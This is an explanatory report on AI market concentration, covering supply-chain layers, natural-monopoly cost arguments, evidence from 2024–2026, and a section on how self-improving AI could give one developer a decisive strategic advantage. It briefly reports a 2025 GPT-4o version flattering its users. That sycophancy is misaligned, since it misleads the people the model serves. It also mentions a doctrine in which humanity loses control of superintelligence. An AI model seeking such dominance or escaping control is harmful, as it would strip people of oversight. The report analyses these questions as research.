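# Does AI Development Tend Toward Monopoly or Competition? Theories and the Evidence of 2025–2026

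## What concentration, diffusion and multipolarity mean in AI

AI developers are the companies and institutes that train their own large general-purpose models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers expect one developer, or one country, to end up with most of the capability and the income and power that come with it. Others expect many developers to stay closely matched. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that if AI one day performs every cognitive task people perform, the market for AI models will become the entire economy, and whoever controls that market would probably hold unprecedented power.

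Concentration means that capability, income or power gathers in a few hands. Diffusion means that a capability, or its use, spreads from those who had it first to others. Multipolarity means that several independent firms or countries hold comparable AI capability. Millions of people can use a technology that two firms control, and twenty firms can compete fiercely inside a single country, so it helps to know what firms, product and kind of advantage a claim refers to.

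### The layers of the industry

In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti divide the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. The chip designer Nvidia also counts five, but leaves out data and puts energy at the bottom. Both lists follow the same order, from physical equipment up to the products people use.

The chain begins with the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Nvidia designs most of the chips, with over 90% of the market according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. It bundles them with CUDA, the industry-standard programming software, so switching to another designer's chips is costly.

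Cloud companies buy these chips, house them in data centres and rent out the processing power, or compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Some developers belong to a company that owns chips. Google DeepMind, for example, probably uses mostly chips owned by its parent, Alphabet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

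The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The OECD still calls the model layer "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, because entry is expensive. But it also finds that a developer's place among the best models for their price lasts only a few months.

Applications are the chatbots, coding assistants and professional tools at the top. Model developers sell some of these themselves. Other companies pay Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model and build their applications on it, as Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. There are many applications, but one product can dominate its niche. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti.

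One layer can therefore be concentrated while the next is competitive. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among model developers, while a single company, Nvidia, supplied chips to all the leading ones.

The layers also affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. The OECD is concerned that firms with this reach can favour their own products and make it harder for customers to leave. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point to Google's chips as new competition for Nvidia, and they prefer to analyse the model layer separately.

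### Training and running, closed and open

A developer pays once to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on a huge quantity of text and exercises. The developer then pays each time somebody uses the model, because running it to produce an answer, which is called inference, takes compute.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. Producing a single answer is cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from the later GPT-4o, which Korinek and Vipra report was close to the cost of producing them. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and Goldstein and Salib guess that serving them costs something like $5 billion.

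Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the training cost per user falls as users multiply. The argument about natural monopoly starts from this fact. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could, a condition economists call subadditive costs. But running costs rise with use, since twice as many answers take roughly twice the compute. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but running costs may still be growing in importance because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task.

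Anyone who has a trained model's parameters, or weights, can run it. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the owner's service. Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it, paying to run it but not for its training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the formal definition requires. A company that downloads one of these models can use and adapt it but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

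As of December 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse, and before it Llama) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM) and DeepSeek. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for 3 December in which Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, and Amazon's new Ergo led the American open-weight models. The strongest American models are mostly closed and the strongest Chinese models mostly open-weight, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also lists open-weight models from OpenAI and Google in its database, and closed ones from Alibaba.

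### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls AI "concentrated" may be answering any of these questions:

- How many developers are near the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date?
- How large is the leader's capability gap?
- How do customers and revenue divide among the developers?
- Could anyone use a lead in AI to impose their will on others?

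The answers can differ, as they did in the spring of 2026. The OECD counted 47 developers, five times as many as little more than two years earlier. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leaders by an average of only four months. Yet just three chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) accounted for about 91% of consumer use in 2026, up from about 85% the year before, according to Fideres' *The A.I. boom is following a familiar script*. None of these figures showed whether a developer could coerce a rival or a government.

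Even the number of developers depends on which ones are counted. The OECD counted 47, but only eight developers had a model that offered the best performance at its price. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and described a far larger group of open-weight developers, among whom adoption was "brutally concentrated". Market shares also need care, because those based on revenue leave out models that people download for free. Meta's Llama, for example, had a large following in 2024 but earned Meta nothing from sales.

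Power is the hardest of these to infer from market data, because a water company can serve a whole city and still obey its regulator, while an AI developer with few customers might be withholding a model far stronger than anything on sale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

Whether AI is multipolar also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. The OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. An industry with eight strong firms may therefore be multipolar by number of firms but have only two poles by country.

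### A gap in time and a gap in points

Lag and capability gap both measure how far a follower is behind the leader. Lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same capability level. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same date.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score. This lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. On that second date it trailed the leader by 31 points, 337 to 368. The gap in points stays the same between releases and widens when the leader releases a stronger model.

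Over longer periods, the pace of the frontier links the two measures. If the frontier rises by *v* points a year and the follower is *L* years behind, the gap in points is *v* × *L*. If the frontier rises by 12 points a year and the follower is six months behind, the gap is 6 points. If progress then speeds up to 30 points a year and the follower cuts its lag to four months, the gap grows to 10 points. An observer could truthfully report that the follower is catching up in time or that it is falling further behind in capability. For a customer who can wait, the lag is probably the better guide. In a direct contest, such as between an attacker and a defender in cybersecurity, the difference in capability at that moment matters more.

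Converting between capability gaps and time gaps is rough because models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It compares those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

The ECI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those values are arbitrary, and only comparisons between models have meaning. A 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other quantities need not rise in proportion. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling in METR's "time horizon", which is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *General capability and capabilities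 generally have no good y-axis* argues that the steady line of the ECI and the exponential curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither really measures capability.

Lag does not depend on how the scale is stretched or squeezed. Rescaling changes every gap in points but not the order of the models, so the dates on which one matched another stay the same. Lag still depends a good deal on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions are not publicly accessible, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

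Both measures also usually cover only the public frontier, meaning released models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

### Spreading the use of AI and spreading the ability to build it

Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. The use of AI has spread much more widely than the ability to build a frontier model, which takes chips, capital and scarce researchers.

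The difference affects who earns the money and who depends on whom. The OECD expects that countries with weak AI industries can still adopt the technology and become more productive. However, they would capture only a limited share of the profits from developing it, and a foreign supplier could raise its prices or restrict access to its best models. A firm or government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides, but the download does not give it the means to build the next one. AI could be widely used even under a monopoly, since a single developer could in principle supply the whole world. Multipolarity requires the ability to build models to spread as well, or at least to stay in several hands.

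### The four positions

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI has characteristics of a natural monopoly and that parts of its supply chain are already monopolistic or oligopolistic. Other writers expect that AI systems able to do AI research could put one developer so far ahead that nobody catches up. Goldstein and Salib expect the market for models to stay competitive. Others expect a lasting oligopoly, in which the same few firms stay at the top without eliminating one another and few newcomers join them. The disagreement is about whether training costs keep rivals out, how fast followers can copy a leader and whether the leader can stop them, whether automated research widens a lead, whether customers leave when a cheaper or better model appears, and how much control of chips, data centres and capital matters.

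## The case that AI is a natural monopoly

Governments regulated the prices and service of railways, electric grids and telephone networks on the ground that one company could run such a network more cheaply than several could. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some applications of machine learning are natural monopolies in the same sense and could face similar rules. The argument applied only to systems that are especially expensive to develop and optimise and that have especially strong network effects, meaning that the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

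This position is unusual in American competition law. McNish (2026) observes that both reformers who want new antitrust rules and defenders of existing doctrine look to competition for solutions rather than to regulated monopoly. Crane (2024) is closer to Narechania and expects some form of regulation to replace antitrust as AI spreads. But Crane doubts that regulators will set prices as they did for railways, and thinks they are more likely to dictate what an AI system must maximise, such as social welfare.

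The economists' version followed in September 2023 with *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023). Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Vipra and Korinek found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable ones and expected intense competition among the rest.

### The cost test

Economists used to define natural monopoly by falling average cost. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* traces that definition to Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook and dates its reign to the end of the 1970s. The modern test compares total costs. Write C(q) for the lowest total cost of producing a quantity q. Costs are subadditive at output Q if

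C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting Q into two positive parts, Q₁ and Q₂.

The simplest cost function for an AI developer is C(q) = F + cq, where F is the cost of training the model, c is the cost of running it to produce one answer, and q is the number of answers. A single firm that supplies all Q answers in the market spends F + cQ. Two firms spend 2F + cQ, or F more, however they divide the customers, because each has to train its own model. The market therefore meets the test for a natural monopoly whenever the training cost is above zero.

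Goldstein and Salib, who reject the natural monopoly argument, offer rough figures of $1 billion for training a model and $5 billion for running it. One firm would then spend $6 billion, and two firms sharing the market would spend $7 billion between them, so the second training run adds about 17% to the total. Four firms would spend $9 billion in total, 50% more than one.

Society can probably tolerate 17%. A newcomer is in a harder position, because the average cost of an answer is c + F/q, which is higher for a firm with a small q. Suppose F is $1 billion, the leader has $5 billion of running costs, and a rival with an equally good model serves a tenth as many requests. The leader spends $1.20 in total for each dollar of running costs, and the rival spends $3. Vipra and Korinek call economies of scale a barrier to entry because a newcomer has to operate at scale to have competitive costs.

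A rival that does reach full scale faces a second problem, a price war. Goldstein and Salib describe a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If somebody builds another, the two owners undercut each other until the price equals the cost of making one more ball, and neither recovers the cost of the factory. An investor who foresees this will not build the second factory. Likewise, an AI developer cannot recover the cost of a finished training run if a price war follows.

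### Fixed cost against the size of the market

Goldstein and Salib reply that $1 billion is small for this market. In their figures, a firm that spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running costs earns more than $10 billion in revenue (they put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion). They argue that fixed cost matters only relative to the demand a firm can reach. Narechania had already conceded part of this in 2022, writing that software's fixed costs may look trivial beside those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition between software firms wastes less. The two sides mostly disagree about how large fixed costs are relative to demand.

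The ratio is the right thing to look at, but these figures understate the burden of fixed costs. They describe OpenAI, the firm with the most users, and a second or third developer has to recover a similar training bill from fewer customers. They also include little beyond a training run. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training cost usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose a lot of money, but attribute the losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth. Most of that spending belongs in F, because a developer that stops doing research soon has an outdated model, and the research bill is the same whether the firm sells a million answers or a billion.

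Goldstein and Salib also argue that a factory has limited capacity. Once the first ping-pong plant is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. In the formula, running costs then rise faster than output, for instance C(q) = F + cq + dq². Splitting production equally between two firms saves dQ²/2, so two firms are cheaper than one whenever that saving exceeds F. A large d seems unlikely in AI. The owner of a trained model can copy it onto as many machines as it can obtain without training it again. Chips and electricity can run short, but two developers who buy from the same suppliers face much the same shortage as one.

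It is uncertain whether the ratio has stayed low in 2026, because developers rarely publish what they spend on a training run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 3.09 a year. As a rough projection, three years at that pace would raise spending from GPT-4's $100 million to about $3 billion. The next table shows why that figure alone is not enough to tell whether the ratio is still low. Only the first row uses Goldstein and Salib's figures, and the others are illustrations.

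| Training cost | Running costs | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| $3 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion | $11 billion | 38% |
| $3 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion | $21 billion | 17% |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion | 40% |

If running costs triple along with training costs, the ratio between them stays the same. Agents' heavy use of tokens, which the OECD describes, pushes running costs up, while cheaper tokens push them down. The reply therefore holds in 2026 if use has grown about as fast as training and research budgets, which is plausible for the largest developers but less so for smaller ones.

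Korinek and Vipra likewise argue that as the investment needed for a leading model grows, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. With $13 billion of revenue and $5 billion of running costs, the remaining $8 billion would pay for eight training runs at $1 billion each, if prices stayed the same. If the cost of training tripled every year and this margin only doubled, the market could support five developers after one year and two after three years. If the margin instead quadrupled every year, the number would rise. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster. A developer willing to stay some months behind the leader faces a much lower fixed cost, F, which is central to the case for lasting competition.

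### One model for many trades

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms can. A developer trains one general model for F and adapts it to each use for a much smaller sum, f. Coding and health advice together cost F + 2f if they share a model, and 2F + 2f if two firms each train their own, so sharing saves F. With ten uses, it saves 9F. Vipra and Korinek expect these savings to be very large, because the same model can plan a holiday and check a program for errors.

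In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman expect that in many fields only one or a few foundation models will emerge for each class of application, such as language or image generation. They add that having more than that may be inefficient, partly because each extra training run uses so much electricity.

Economies of scope favour using one model for many products, but the firm that trains the model does not have to sell all of them. A hospital can pay for access and adapt the model with its own treatment records, which the developer does not have. Vipra and Korinek conclude that model developers may find it difficult to replace such companies entirely. They describe a possible outcome in which one or a few firms produce the leading models and many firms in other industries use them.

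### Scarce people and scarce data

Early entrants may also have secured the people and data that a newcomer needs. In a 2021 McKinsey survey that Korinek and Vipra cite, 32% of respondents found hiring AI data scientists very difficult and another 46% found it somewhat difficult. Researchers want plenty of compute and able colleagues, so a new firm often has to pay a premium to hire them away from a market leader. Secrecy adds to the newcomer's disadvantage, and it has increased since Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017. In 2023, OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4.

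But researchers can leave and start rivals, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the frontier is contestable for someone willing to spend enough. Goldstein and Salib describe Google as the obvious candidate for AI monopolist in 2017, when it had the transformer, ample money and huge computing resources. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Scarce talent makes entry more expensive, but it has not kept newer firms from reaching the frontier.

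The argument about data starts from the fact that developers are using up the good text on the public internet. Website owners have also begun to block data collection. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Companies such as Google and Meta hold enormous private stores of search queries, videos and posts, while others have to buy data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports deals for proprietary data reaching hundreds of millions of dollars.

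*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that data is not currently a barrier, because developers can get it free, buy it in a thriving market, or generate synthetic data where they lack real data. It also notes that start-ups have outcompeted companies with far more user data, and the record of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this. However, a data purchase of several hundred million dollars is another fixed cost, and synthetic data takes compute to produce. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that when such techniques succeed, they lower the data barrier but raise the compute barrier. Scarce data is therefore mainly another reason F is large.

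### Whether users make the model better

Narechania's most distinctive argument concerns the data that customers create. The first product on the market attracts users, whose requests and reactions become training data. The developer uses that data to improve the product, which attracts more users. A rival that starts later has less data and less recent data. Narechania thought this might give the first firm "an insurmountable lead". If so, the monopoly would come from the product's quality and would not depend on how F compares with running costs.

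The economists never put as much weight on this. Vipra and Korinek called network effects relatively minor in 2023, and in 2024 they wrote that user data was not the main source of improvement. They also cite a theoretical result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if each additional batch of data adds sufficiently less than the one before. A follower with a million conversations may then gain more from the next one than a leader with a billion.

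Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that leading models now improve largely through reinforcement learning. The developer gives a model hard problems with answers that a computer can check, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make the successful reasoning more likely. They argue that progress depends on engineers who build good problems and virtual environments, and that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Too much of it can even do harm. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib link to excessive training on user preferences.

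Narechania and Sitaraman list reinforcement learning among the methods that give an advantage to the firm with the most users. Part of the disagreement is about how the technique is used. More users help when a chatbot learns from people's ratings of its answers, but it needs no users to learn from mathematics problems with known solutions.

AI agents blur that distinction. A coding agent works for hours in a customer's software, and the record of its work may include what it tried, which tests the program passed and whether the customer kept the result. That is close to a reinforcement learning environment in which the customer sets the problem and judges the result. Narechania and Sitaraman note that model developers can set the terms for using data from other companies' applications in future models. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that data from users and operations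 combines with licensed, public and synthetic data to strengthen incumbents through training, deployment and continuous improvement. The International Center for Law & Economics disputes that such effects shield incumbents from competition.

Radsch gives a reason to take the user-data argument seriously again, but it still needs to be tested by comparing two similar models, only one of which trained on a large record of agents' work for customers. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether such records teach a model much that engineers could not build into a training environment themselves. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might matter again for practical work. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, but they wonder whether that person would be a customer or someone the developer pays to teach the model.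 If developers can hire the teachers, a large customer base gives them less of an advantage.

### How a competitive market could tip

A market tips when it shifts to one supplier after a period of rivalry. On Korinek and Vipra's account, which is modeled on the digital platforms of the early 2000s, a price war can be an early stage of monopoly. In those markets a first mover appeared, and many others entered in the hope of monopoly profits. The firms competed fiercely at a loss for years, until the losses became unsustainable and most of them gave up. The survivors then began to earn monopoly profits.

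Four forces pushed digital platforms toward monopoly: economies of scale and scope, network effects, learning from user data, and user inertia. Foundation models have the same economies of scale and scope. Their direct network effects are weak, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, and the effect of learning from user data is uncertain. Korinek and Vipra think inertia makes it vastly more difficult for a competitor to attract users away. Flat monthly subscriptions add to this inertia by discouraging people from paying for a second service. Korinek and Vipra also describe a force specific to AI, which is that a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster.

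Something like a shake-out began among the smaller developers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing at the frontier was an important reason for all three deals.

Differences in taste make a market less likely to tip toward one firm. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and the other for mathematics, and Goldstein and Salib expect many to keep paying for both. Narechania made the same point about song recommendation services, where one might match genres and another lyrics. A market that has tipped toward one firm can also tip toward another, as social networking did when users left MySpace for Facebook.

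Vertical integration, in which one company owns or controls successive stages of production, is a separate danger. It lets a firm that is strong at one stage weaken rivals at the next, though it does not make a single model cheaper to supply. In 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Companies with data-rich platforms can train on that data while denying other developers access to it. A model developer can also favour some of its customers, as OpenAI did when it gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4.

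Narechania and Sitaraman use this argument to argue that open models are unlikely to end the big companies' dominance, because people who download a model may still need those companies' clouds to run it at scale. The argument is good for the cloud but weaker for models, since a cloud company can earn money from several competing developers. OpenAI does not seem to have been trapped either. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 that included Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing.

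### From one leader to sixteen

Korinek and Vipra changed their account quickly. In September 2023 they described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant technological lead, and they used the term natural monopoly in their abstract. By April 2024, in the abstract of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they wrote instead of a "tendency towards concentration". *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of their next version, counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 in October 2024. The full paper, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, counted 16 in November.

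The leaders were also close to one another. Korinek and Vipra used a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without a fixed marking scheme. The results are converted into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a lead of Δ points has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of winning a comparison. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so it would win about 55% of the time. It led the original GPT-4 by 154 points, so it would win about 71% of those comparisons.

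Prices also fell. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, c.

The $100 million cost of training GPT-4 did not deter about 15 other developers. This is strong evidence against the idea that the cost of training would protect the first developer to reach a given level. OpenAI's technical lead shrank even though it had by far the most users, which also counts against the idea that user data quickly feeds back into better models.

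The count does not show that costs are no longer subadditive, because one developer could have served the same customers for less than sixteen that each paid for a training programme. Nor does a price close to c show that the competition can last, because such a price contributes little to F. Investors were covering the shortfall, presumably in the hope of larger profits later, as they did with the early platforms. The count also does not measure how many developers had reached the frontier. A developer that passed the original GPT-4 in late 2024 had caught up with a model from March 2023, and the frontier had advanced since then.

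If several firms left the market and prices then rose, that would be evidence for natural monopoly. Instead, the OECD's price index had fallen far below its January 2024 level by April 2026. The cost structure that worried Vipra and Korinek in 2023 is still there, but so far it has not been strong enough to leave the market to one firm.

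## The case that self-improving AI would hand one developer a decisive lead

One force that Korinek and Vipra thought might tip the AI market is that the developer with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, even without customers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on where this could lead: "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The claim concerns the few developers at the frontier after AI takes over most AI research, so low prices and many competitors before then are weak evidence against it.

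### From Good to Bostrom

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good imagined educating a machine to the level of "the baby Newton and better", teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to then advance faster than ever, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

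Good was comparing machines with people, and gave no reason why the first developer would stay ahead of the second. He did want there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. But he supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to connect themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that an intelligence explosion would happen in a single system. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability", in which that system becomes far more intelligent than anything around it within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI that rewrites its own algorithms creates a feedback loop. According to a 2008 passage in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, such a loop should either peter out quickly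 or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into an argument about rivals by comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it side by side. If it lasts hours or days, the leader finishes before a follower a few weeks behind has begun. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. If takeoff is short compared with the lag, the leader may end it with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

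A developer with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, though Bostrom thought a superintelligent system might have fewer reasons to hold back. The developer would also have to keep control of the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) separates a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to build superintelligence gains military and economic dominance, from an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of it and the first developer gains nothing.

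### The loop, step by step

In recent versions of the argument, a company's whole research operation takes the place of the single program that rewrites itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software, because a developer can put a better algorithm to work almost immediately, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The loop runs like this:

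1. A developer trains a model that can do research work, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The developer runs many copies of it on computers it already has.
3. The copies find better algorithms, training data and methods. Some of these make the model cheaper to run, so the same chips hold more copies. Others make the next model more capable.
4. The developer gives the research to the improved model, and the cycle starts again with a larger or better workforce.

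The second step is to estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than current models do.

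Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that past algorithmic progress suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also found possible ways around two other obstacles, the months that training takes and the cost of experiments.

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still chose research goals and checked results, so AI was not yet improving itself without human help. Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless said that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

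### When progress speeds up

When AI helps to build AI, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles software capability. Economists call the number of capability doublings per doubling of input the returns to research effort, *r*, so *r* must be above 1. Acceleration is not guaranteed, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work.

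Chan and colleagues derive the condition from a standard growth equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A large β means ideas quickly become harder to find, and a large λ means extra researchers add a lot. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better artificial researchers. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* equals 1, the rate stays constant, which is the exact balance Yudkowsky thought unlikely. If *r* is below 1, the rate falls.

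*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for acceleration at the point where the research productivity gained from a better model outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. This threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence, so even a brilliant model could be below it if the remaining problems were hard enough.

Most published estimates of *r* are a little above 1, but they are very uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 1.25 from earlier work by Erdil and colleagues. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models, about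 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1. The widest interval is 0.38 to 2.7.

Counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields and most of what goes on inside companies. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. It gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold, but leaves out academic research that OpenAI used.

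All of these estimates come from years in which compute grew very fast. Some of the apparent progress in software may have been possible only because of the extra chips, in which case *r* would be lower once compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise *r*.

Even if *r* is above 1, takeoff could last one year or many. Chan and colleagues use averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues list as an obstacle. *GATE* uses λ =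 0.4 and β = 0.32, though it counts all research spending as input. With those values and the same first doubling, reaching ten times the pace would take more than six years and about 41 doublings, and software might well hit its physical limits first.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. One reader complained that half the inputs to part of the estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The inputs are informed guesses, and using them in equations does not make them more reliable.

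### How a steady lag becomes a growing gap

The leader and its followers could all go through an intelligence explosion, so the argument for a decisive lead depends on whether the explosion would widen the gap between them.

If the follower is always four months behind and the leader's capability doubles every six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/6), or about 1.6. If progress runs four times as fast, capability doubles every month and a half, and the same four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(4/1.5), or about 6.3. Capability here has to be measured by something that can sensibly double, such as the amount of research a fixed stock of chips can do.

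A constant four-month lag already assumes that the follower speeds up too, once it reaches the capability the leader had when it sped up. But the follower might speed up on the same day as the leader, perhaps because both can rent the same research model, or it might never speed up. This table shows where both stand one year after the leader's rate of progress quadruples.

| When the follower speeds up | Leader's advantage | Lag |
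|---|---|---|
| Same day as the leader | 1.6 times | 1 month |
| Four months later, at the same capability | 6.3 times | 4 months |
| Never | About 100 times | 10 months |

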